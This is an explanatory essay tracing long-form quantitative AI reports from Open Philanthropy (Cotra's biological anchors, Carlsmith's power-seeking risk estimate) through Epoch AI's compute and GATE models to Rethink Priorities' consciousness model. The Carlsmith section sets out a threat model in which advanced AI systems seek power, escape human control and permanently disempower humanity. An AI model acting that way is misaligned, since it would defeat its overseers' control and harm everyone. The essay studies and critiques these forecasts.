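# How the long-form quantitative AI report spread from Open Philanthropy to Epoch AI, think tanks and governments

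## What Open Philanthropy's AI reports looked like

A long-form quantitative report on AI answers a question about AI with a stated model and uncertainty, supporting appendices and outside review. Typical questions are when a certain kind of system will arrive and how likely it is to lead to catastrophe. The American funder Open Philanthropy published the best-known early examples between 2017 and 2023. Research groups, think tanks and governments have since published long documents on the same questions, some close to the original form and some sharing little with it beyond length and subject.

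Open Philanthropy was part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The blogger Scott Alexander put that money at $20 billion in *Biological Anchors*, probably most of what was then available for AI safety. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but its early AI reports carry the old name.

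Open Philanthropy funds malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and AI safety, and has to decide how much to give to each. For AI, that decision depended on guesses about a technology that nobody had yet built. In a 2024 list of its staff's writings, Open Philanthropy explained that it began funding AI safety partly because it thought AI might be "transformative", meaning that its effect on society would match that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and led it for many years, had argued in 2016 that the chance of such AI by 2036 was better than 10%. Estimates like this affect how grant money is divided, so it matters whether other people can check them.

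Most of the reports came from the "Worldview Investigations" team, which Joe Carlsmith joined when it was new, at the start of 2019, and later led. As he recalled in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the team's job was to examine and write down the beliefs behind the funder's priorities. Someone summed up these beliefs early on as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The point was to let a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the funder's staff follow the case and either accept it or point to the mistake. The team modeled this on GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose public write-ups let a donor trace why it thinks a bednet charity is good value. Carlsmith and his colleagues did not expect many people to read that closely, but they hoped the mere possibility of a spot check would improve their own thinking.

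The reports also gave their authors' own views, which a ministry can't easily let its staff do in its publications. The 2024 list states that Open Philanthropy had no "institutional view" on AI and that staff often disagreed.

### The guide to reasoning transparency

In a guide to "reasoning transparency", Luke Muehlhauser (2017), another member of staff, had already set out how such a document should present its reasoning. The guide starts from the question readers bring to any analysis, which is how they should change their views in response to it. Its three main recommendations are that writers open with a summary of the key takeaways, with links to the sections that argue for them, show which considerations matter most to those takeaways, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

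The last of these is the unusual one, and two of Muehlhauser's examples show how wide a range of evidence it allows. His colleague David Roodman, who had studied the risk of a solar storm on the scale of the one in 1859, reported raising his best estimate from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0% to 11.6%. Those figures came from a statistical model, so the precision made sense. Muehlhauser himself, writing about insomnia treatments, guessed that a better way of measuring sleep might cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, but added that the numbers came from vague memories of conversations and could be off by an order of magnitude. Both passages meet the standard, because even the second tells the reader how little evidence supports its estimate.

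Muehlhauser also listed about eighteen kinds of support for a claim, from careful examination of studies the author feels qualified to assess, to shallow skimming and expert opinion the author can't judge, to general intuition. He liked a phrase from one of his own reports, "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", and said it would rarely appear in a scientific paper. He thought scientific papers did some things well, such as methods sections and open data, but that their authors often said little about how confident they were in each claim and sometimes cited an entire book without a page number.

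He thought most analysts should not attempt as many endnotes as GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which had 125. He also did not think every claim needed a probability. "Plausible" or "seems likely" was enough for a side remark, while a premise that the conclusion depended on deserved a number if the effort was worth it. So when a later Open Philanthropy report attaches a percentage to a claim, the author usually thought that part of the argument depended on that claim.

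None of the three recommendations calls for a model or an outside reviewer. Both came with the AI reports, and the two most debated reports are worth examining in detail.

### Biological anchors: when will the computation be affordable?

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report of more than 200 pages on when transformative AI might arrive. In her release post, Cotra (2020), *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the graphs on social media.

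Developers train a modern AI model by running it through an enormous number of examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP. Cotra asked in which year some AI project would be able to obtain the compute needed to train a transformative model. This is narrower than asking when transformative AI will arrive, because it assumes that such AI will come from training a very large model and that compute is the bottleneck. But people can measure training compute and extrapolate it.

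The affordable side of the comparison is a product of three things:

effective compute in a given year = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much more one operation achieves than it did with 2020 methods. The forecast date is the first year this product reaches the requirement.

Suppose a transformative model needs 10^30 FLOP, a project can afford 10^26 today, and the affordable amount grows tenfold every two years. The gap is a factor of 10^4, or four tenfold steps, so the wait is eight years. If the requirement is actually a hundred times higher, the wait grows by two steps, or four years. But if the original requirement is right and tenfold growth takes four years instead of two, the wait doubles to sixteen years. A twofold error in the growth rate therefore matters more here than a hundredfold error in the requirement, and this sensitivity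 to the growth rate turned out to be important.

The research group Epoch AI summarized the main assumptions in Cotra's actual forecast in 2022. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on a single training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years up to a cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, the post-2025 rates produce a tenfold increase about every two and a half years, not far from the toy case.

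The computation needed to train a transformative model is much harder to estimate, because nobody has trained one, so there is nothing to extrapolate from. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into "training" it. Several answers are reasonable, so she used six, the biological anchors of the title, and weighted each.

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
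|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power; feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
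| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate when the task is guessing the next word, but might take years when it is running a research programme. Cotra named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty. Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found her treatment of it the most contentious part of the analysis.

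Each anchor is a spread of values around a central estimate. Combining the spreads by weight gives the probability, for any year, that the requirement is below what a project could afford by then. That probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040. The biggest reason was that she now required less of the AI, because she had come to think that automating AI research alone would be enough to set off the rest.

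Both dates are now outdated. In 2026, Alexander examined what went wrong with the first in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using growth figures measured by Epoch AI. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while the forecast implied 3.6-fold. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, but she had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, and it actually tripled each year. In the toy case, four tenfold increases take about seven years at the forecast rate and about four at the measured rate. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a successor model by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, the output moved to 2030.

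Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her other three main components, that her estimate relied on one study of image classifiers, and that many readers would want to change it. Muehlhauser had asked for this kind of disclosure, and it let a stranger find the fault six years later and fix it in an afternoon. But Cotra's calculations didn't include the doubt she had expressed in the text. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that the model used single fixed values for rates such as algorithmic efficiency when it could have treated them as uncertain. The published distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now common among forecasters.

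People disagreed about what such a model is for. In the comments under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, compared it to a climate model and thought everyone should derive their dates from some variation of it. He argued that someone who believes data is the bottleneck can still use the framework by changing the inputs. He did this himself and got a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, considered this flexibility damning. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked why people don't admit that the intuition comes first, if one framework yields 2030 or 2050 depending on who sets the inputs. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he granted that people fit models to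 what they already believe.

Yudkowsky seems right about where the number comes from, but that is less of an objection to writing the model down. Two people who say "2030" and "2050" can do little except repeat themselves. If they share a spreadsheet, they can find out that they disagree about the requirement, or about one growth rate, and look for evidence on that.

### Carlsmith's six premises

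The second example, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is mostly philosophical and contains hardly any data. It examines the argument that AI systems might escape human control and permanently take power, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential (an existential catastrophe). At the end, Carlsmith gives each of six premises a credence, meaning his own probability that it is true. All six concern the period up to 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the result.

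Carlsmith called the systems in question APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent how gaining power over people would help them. Carlsmith stated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

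| Premise, by 2070 | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
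| This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The "~5%" in the abstract is the product of these credences. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Readers can redo the calculation with different credences. For example, raising only the third and fifth from 40% to 60% increases the total from 5.1% to 11.6%.

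Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%. When he left Open Philanthropy in 2025, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy the future of the human species. That claim is broader and gives no time frame, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimates.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Years before Carlsmith used this style of reasoning, Yudkowsky named it the "multiple-stage fallacy" in a 2016 Facebook post. He described it as listing stages that must all happen before an event, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump even odds of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time of the post, Trump had cleared four.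 Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

Yudkowsky blamed three errors. People multiply the probabilities they hold today, when they should ask how likely each later stage would seem if the earlier ones had already happened. They overlook other possible routes to the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes any outcome look unlikely. For example, ten stages at 70% each give a total probability below 3%. In 2025 he called Carlsmith's 5% estimate a blatant case of this reasoning.

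Carlsmith avoided the simple form of the first error by conditioning every premise on those before it. A subtler form, which Yudkowsky also described, is harder to avoid. To judge the fifth premise, a reader has to imagine that AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, and then ask how much that would have taught everyone about AI. People tend to revise their views less when they imagine such an event than they would if they saw it happen. As for other routes to the outcome, Carlsmith had said at the start that he was examining one version of the worry and that there were others. His 5% is therefore not a figure for all AI risk, though people have often quoted it as if it were.

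People who replied defended the method more than the number. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds of cryonics working had been Yudkowsky's worst example, answered that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he would like to see more cases of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. Another commenter remembered top forecasters at the Good Judgment Project, a research programme on prediction, using it all the time. In a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith conceded that the worry was real but argued that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things must all go wrong. He had added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and also reversed it so that the reader estimates the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

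The best evidence that multiplying probabilities does not force a low answer comes from Nate Soares of MIRI, a critic on Yudkowsky's side. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he multiplied his own quick estimates and got 77%, which he thought was still a little low because of the multi-stage problem. He attributed the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% to substantive disagreement about AI. That looks correct, because the format can lower an estimate somewhat, but not by that much.

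Yudkowsky's larger grievance was about money. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were typical of those that would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. One person with some inside knowledge agreed that a median of about 30 years and a risk of about 10% fairly summarised the organisation's beliefs around 2020. Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had felt like more than enough to justify urgent action, and that he had spent much of his time asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. Another participant thought that most of the safety grants were aimed at worlds with shorter timelines and higher risk than the two reports gave. These are recollections from interested parties, years after the event. If they are accurate, the reports influenced the budget less than their form suggests,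 because a one-in-ten chance was already enough for a funder of that size to act.

### Four marks, and some neighbouring kinds of document

Although Cotra's report comes with a Python program and Carlsmith's calculations can be done on a pocket calculator, the two reports share four features. These features can be used to test whether a later report descends from them.

A report in the Open Philanthropy style has an explicit model, with the quantities and relations written out so that a reader can change an input and recompute the conclusion. A chart of results without the inputs is not enough. The report states its uncertainty about particular claims, not only in a preface. Its appendices help readers test the argument. Carlsmith's, for example, worked through his argument a second way, and one of Davidson's linked to economists' reviews and his exchanges with the sceptics among them.

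The reports were also reviewed, though not always by outsiders. A participant in the 2025 exchange with Yudkowsky remembered the team's investigations taking more than a year, with a long "last mile" of expert comment before publication. The reviews of Carlsmith's report are public. Cotra's draft went through an internal process before its release, and the public folder of reviews includes one that her colleague Roodman wrote in April 2020, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. An external review by Jennifer Lin appeared in 2022, two years after the draft.

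Journal articles also have reviewers, but those reviewers can block publication, which Open Philanthropy's could not. Readers could compare Carlsmith's estimate of 5% with the 77% given by Soares, one of his reviewers, and decide for themselves. Journal articles also tend to be shorter, and seldom give the author's own probability that the main claim is true. A consultancy report may rest on a model as detailed as Cotra's, but the firm usually shares only the charts, so the client can't check the model for errors such as a bad growth rate. A policy brief recommends something to an official in a few pages, whereas Carlsmith's report runs to dozens of pages and sets aside, in its opening caveats, the question of what anyone should do about the risk.

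## Epoch AI: models built on measured trends

When Cotra wrote her report, few people kept public records of how fast AI's inputs were growing. In 2021 a group of volunteers began going through published work on AI models and estimating how much computation had gone into training each one. By early 2022 they had figures for more than 100 models. Their study, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, did well enough that they founded Epoch AI that April.

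The seven founders included Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla, who became director. Open Philanthropy funded the early work, and Davidson advised the group. At launch, Epoch AI described its mission as clarifying when and how transformative AI would arrive, which was Open Philanthropy's question too. It planned to measure trends in machine learning, use the measurements as inputs to forecasting models, and use the models to identify which trends were most worth measuring.

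Epoch AI could therefore measure some of what Open Philanthropy's authors had to estimate by judgment. Cotra, for example, had assumed how spending on the largest training runs would change over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. The cost had roughly tripled each year, although any single estimate could be several times too high or too low. Epoch AI also found that training compute had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. The database behind such figures now covers more than 3,200 systems, and anyone can download it.

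### Estimating training compute

Developers often don't report how much compute they used, so someone has to work it out. In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described two ways to do this. The first counts operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, so:

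training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The second method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Sevilla and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models.

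Both methods work for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training took 72 days (6.2 million seconds) on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 10^26 FLOP. At 30% utilisation the total is 3 × 10^25, and at 40% it is 4 × 10^25, the figure Epoch AI uses.

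Few cases are this easy, since many companies keep details of their chips and data secret. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database labels each estimate by its precision. "Confident" means accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. These labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. A "Confident" estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a 90% confidence interval of about 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

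At 4.4-fold growth a year, an error of a factor of 3 is only about nine months of progress. Errors in single estimates also have much less effect on the slope of a line fitted through hundreds of models, unless most of the errors are in the same direction and that bias changes over time. Cotra's dates were most sensitive to this slope.

### Can training runs keep growing until 2030?

The most thorough use of these measurements is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and were growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would bring them to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, a model from 2019 that could barely write coherent text. Epoch AI examined whether this was physically possible. It mostly left aside whether anyone would pay for it, though it estimated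 that the necessary chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Four things might get in the way, and each sets a ceiling on the largest run possible by 2030.

| Constraint | What sets the ceiling | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity that one company can direct to a single run | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Output of advanced packaging and fast memory | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
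| Data | Text, images and video on the internet | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Steps that chips must carry out one after another | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power is likely to be the first constraint. An H100 draws up to 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's training run. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much computation per watt by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (GW).

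To estimate the supply of power, Epoch AI started from the capacity of US data centres in 2024, about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year, in line with several forecasts, would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030, and uses other than AI would take 60. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run. That comes to 8 GW, which is enough, but not by much. The full range, from 2 to 45 GW, is so wide partly because the power left for AI is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew by 10% a year, only about 11 GW would be left, and at 20% it would be nearly 60.

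Chip supply allows a slightly larger training run. In 2024 the bottlenecks were the packaging that joins processors to memory, and the fast memory itself. Recent growth and manufacturers' plans suggested that production could rise by 30% to 100% a year. Epoch AI divided the chips among competing companies, set some aside for serving users, and reached a median estimate of the equivalent of 100 million H100s for one run, or 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Staying on trend would take about 20 million.

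The data ceiling depends on the finding, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, that developers get the most from their compute when they increase data and parameters together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so this model would take about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which is short of the target. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens if developers can encode an image or a second of video in about 22 tokens. Nobody knows that conversion rate well (the appendix considers anything from 2 to 290), so the range for data is the widest. Epoch AI also left out text written by AI models, which might remove the limit, though using it would take more compute.

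Latency is a more distant problem. A model learns from its data in batches, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Adding chips can't reduce the time this takes below a certain minimum, and beyond a certain size, bigger batches stop helping. A run of fixed length can therefore process only a limited number of batches. With batches of 60 million tokens and a run of nine months, delays inside each server would cap training at about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, and delays between servers would lower the cap further.

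A program produces the ranges by running the calculation many times with different inputs. For each input, Epoch AI's staff chose a low, middle and high value (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles). They also linked inputs that should move together, so that, for example, when the program draws fast growth in power supply, it tends to draw fast growth in chip production too. Doubt about a growth rate now widens the range of results, which answers Hobbhahn's objection to Cotra's fixed rates. The staff still based the percentiles partly on what they call in the appendix "our own guesses and intuitions". Epoch AI published the code and the inputs, and thanked 22 people for their help, including Cotra.

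### The forecast in late 2026

Readers can already check some inputs to the 2030 forecast, though not yet the forecast itself. In the 2024 model, chip production grows by 30% to 100% a year and each year's new chips run 44% faster than the previous year's. Together these rates imply that the total computing power of new chips would grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI put actual growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, within that range. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, as many as the most optimistic forecast for Nvidia's H100 sales in all of 2024.

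Growth of 2.5-fold a year is slower than the fourfold growth of training runs, but developers started with a lot of spare capacity. Epoch AI had calculated that the H100s due in 2024 could support a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP, over a hundred times larger than any so far.

The case on power looks weaker. In later work with the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, Epoch AI estimated that training used only about a third of AI's power. Experiments and inference (running finished models for users) used the rest. If the leading company split its share of the 30 GW that way in 2030, its largest training run would get about 3 GW, half of what it needs. The company could still move most of its capacity to training during a big run, as the 2024 analysis assumed, but it would have to take that capacity from paying customers and other research.

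Construction time is another difficulty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* compares xAI's Colossus data centre, which needs around 300 MW and took 122 days to build, with Meta's Hyperion, which will need more than 1.5 GW and take four to five years. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, makes the stronger claim that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 and that natural text will run out at about the same time.

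Epoch AI was more confident in *AI in 2030* (September 2025), its most recent long report on the subject. It argued that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy would likely continue to 2030. It thought the most credible causes of a break in these trends were a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of the research, which could speed things up. This forecast is compatible with the warning about construction times, because slower exponential growth is still exponential. But a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 needs close to the full fourfold rate, and that part of the 2024 forecast now looks less secure than the part about chips.

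### GATE: from compute to economic growth

In March 2025 Epoch AI released a much more ambitious model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which simulates what happens to the world economy as AI takes over people's work. The model has three linked parts.

The first part turns money into compute. Investment buys chips and funds research that makes both chips and software more efficient. Hardware improvements help only new chips, but software improvements also help every existing one. Research has diminishing returns. With the default settings, doubling spending on software research makes efficiency grow only about 10% faster, and each doubling of efficiency slows later growth by about 20%.

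Next, the model converts compute into automation. AI starts out doing 10% of all tasks in the economy, and that share stays flat until training compute reaches roughly 10^30.5 FLOP. Each tenfold increase after that adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5 FLOP. Using more compute to run an AI system can replace some of the compute used to train it.

The third part turns automation into output. AI systems ("digital workers") and people carry out tasks, which combine with buildings, machines and other capital to produce goods. The tasks depend on each other, so a shortage of one limits what the others can contribute. Suppose AI could do unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks, and everyone moved into the other 70%. Under the default settings, the economy's total labour input would level off at about 2.5 times what it would be with people doing everything, however many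 chips were added. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling would be about 350 times. Some of the extra output goes back into chips and research, which lead to more automation. An imaginary planner chooses how much to reinvest, aiming to maximise consumption over all future years, with later years given less weight.

GATE has measured or at least documented values for the price of chips, the size of the largest training run and the pace of software progress. But for the 10^36.5 FLOP at which AI can do everything, Epoch AI used a rough central estimate from Cotra's 2020 report, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41 based on her distribution. Five years of measurement had replaced most of her other inputs, but this one still rested on her judgement. The evidence is also weak for another influential input, which is how far short of full automation AI starts to take over more tasks.

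The model's results surprised its builders. At the launch, Epoch AI reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the level at the time. Growth during automation could be 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year. With the default settings, the modelled world economy grows by 23% in 2027, and growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The 2.5-fold ceiling helps explain this, because even that much extra labour is a huge boost if it arrives within a few years.

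### Objections to GATE

In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. The episode is mostly friendly, and they liked the way GATE separates the compute for training a model from the compute for running it. But they thought the curve linking compute to automation was arbitrary. They also objected that GATE uses a single number for how easily any task can replace any other, so the figure is the same for, say, trimming hedges and driving buses. Benzell wanted a version in which no takeoff happens, but when he entered the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, the world economy was still growing by 10% a year in 2030.

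Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, was more positive and thought the paper could appear in a good economics journal. His main worry was that the relation between people and AI stays fixed. An AI that starts out doing routine work for experts might later replace or supervise them, and that could change the results. He also wanted more on how taxes, subsidies and the side effects of research would pull investment away from the planner's ideal.

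Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite objection. He thought GATE in effect ignored the possibility of AI becoming much faster or better at research than people. Its setting for an unusually fast takeoff (the 95th percentile) was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) replied for Epoch AI in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They agreed that 23% growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely and added three assumptions to slow growth in the model: AI companies miss out on much of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and workers can't move to new tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it passed 30% around full automation. Making tasks harder to substitute for each other usually didn't prevent a takeoff either.

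This shows that the result doesn't depend on one optimistic setting, but it doesn't answer Benzell's complaint, because AI eventually learns to do everything in every version. Even when the imaginary planner who decides investment is unsure of this, the true path still ends in full automation. GATE also lets AI do physical work without paying for robots, so its assumptions nearly guarantee a large acceleration.

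GATE's investment figures are a harder test, because people could compare them with reality straight away. The model's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, over a hundred times the $200 billion a year it takes as its starting point for actual spending on compute. Adding research spillovers and investor doubt brought the ideal down from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho said they could not fully explain the gap, but thought it was some reason to believe that the world invests too little in AI. It seems at least as good a reason to doubt the model. They were also reassured that critics attacked GATE from both sides, but Greenblatt and the economists were criticising different parts of the model and could all be right.

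In its documentation, Epoch AI describes these numbers as conditional forecasts, which depend on the assumptions, rather than its own forecasts, and recommends GATE for broad patterns only. Cotra, by contrast, presented her probabilities as her own. GATE's users can change any input and run the model again, but following its reasoning is harder. Carlsmith's argument had six numbers, while GATE has more than forty, as an Epoch AI staff member wrote a year later in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, along with optional extras that can make it unstable. Golub said he had not come away with a version of the main idea clear enough to explain to a colleague on the walk to the car park. He still thought writing the equations down was valuable, because it gave people "a starting point to argue about".

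### Long reports among other products

GATE and the 2030 analysis are in Open Philanthropy's style, with explicit models, long appendices and named outside commenters, but they are not typical of Epoch AI's publications. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that the organisation had taken on hundreds of projects in three years. He described databases of models, chips and supercomputers, and frequent short analyses of the data. Epoch AI published the 2026 finding on chip sales in this form, as a brief "data insight" on a single trend. It also tests new models and builds benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Its paying clients may get a short private report.

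In 2022 Epoch AI wanted to know when transformative AI would arrive. It now calls itself a "data-first research nonprofit" and aims more broadly to improve society's understanding of AI. Sevilla wrote that it makes no official policy recommendations and takes no position on whether faster AI progress would be good, which its staff disagree about. Much of its influence on forecasting comes through other people's models, such as Crox's update of Davidson's model, which relied on Epoch AI's growth figures.

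## Rethink Priorities and Forethought: models of value, minds and runaway progress

Epoch AI could replace some of Cotra's guesses with measurements because companies train many models and buy many chips. Nobody can measure how many machines are conscious, and AI has never taken over its own development, so there is no past case to study. Rethink Priorities and Forethought have still built explicit models of these questions, and their reports are among the closest in form to Open Philanthropy's.

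Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, was Epoch AI's fiscal sponsor in Epoch's early years. Before Rethink Priorities turned to AI consciousness, it was known for its work on animals. From 2021 to 2022, its Moral Weight Project estimated each species' "welfare range", roughly how good or bad its experiences can get compared with a human's. Such estimates help funders compare, for example, a malaria charity with a campaign for better hen housing. According to *Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Project*, the evidence on animals' behaviour and abilities was patchy, so the staff reported a spread of simulated results. Epoch AI later did the same in its 2030 forecast.

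Rethink Priorities also built a cross-cause model, software for comparing spending on global health, animal welfare and the prevention of existential catastrophe. Users enter their own ranges for the uncertain quantities and see how much the result changes. Like Open Philanthropy's reports, these models were meant for funders.

### The Digital Consciousness Model

In January 2026 the group applied the approach to AI. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly the evidence suggests that an AI system has subjective experiences. People may owe some consideration to a system that has them, but if they wrongly believe a system does, they may look after it at the expense of humans and animals.

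Researchers don't agree on what makes anything conscious, so the model includes 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories. According to global workspace theory, for example, a system is conscious when it broadcasts selected information to many specialised parts of itself. Other stances are informal, such as the view that something is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

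Each stance has its own calculation, arranged in levels. At the top is the question of whether the system is conscious. Below that are 20 general features, such as attention, self-modelling and biological similarity. At the bottom are 206 indicators, which are more specific properties that an expert can try to assess, such as whether the system is made of carbon compounds or can tell how likely it is to succeed at a task. In between, about 70 subfeatures group related indicators, so that twenty tests of grammar, for example, don't outweigh two tests of meaning just because there are more of them.

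Shiller and colleagues gave every system a prior probability of consciousness of 1/6, before considering any evidence. For each stance, they then graded the relevant features on "support", which is how much more common a feature is among conscious systems than among others, and "demandingness", which is how rare it is among systems that aren't conscious. They chose the grades from a nine-point verbal scale after reading the literature and consulting specialists, and used a formula to turn the grades into probabilities.

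The "biological analogy" stance, which treats consciousness as a biological phenomenon, shows how this works. Biological similarity gets the highest grade for both support and demandingness. The formula turns this into an assumption that about 89% of conscious systems have the feature and only 2% of the others do, a ratio of 45. By Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

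A prior of 1/6 is odds of 1 to 5. If a system is biologically similar to known conscious beings, the odds are multiplied by 45 and become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If it isn't, the odds are multiplied by 11%/98%, or about 0.11, and the probability falls to 2%. The full model adds five weaker features to this stance but gives similar results, 0.96 for humans and 0.02 for language models.

Nobody observes the features directly, so the program infers them from the indicators, using ratios of the same kind. Experts gave a probability that each indicator was present. If their average was 80%, the program counted the indicator as present in about 80% of several hundred runs, then averaged the results. Sixteen experts assessed language models, though only six answered every question. Two experts assessed chickens, and the team supplied its own answers for humans and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot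 that followed a simple script.

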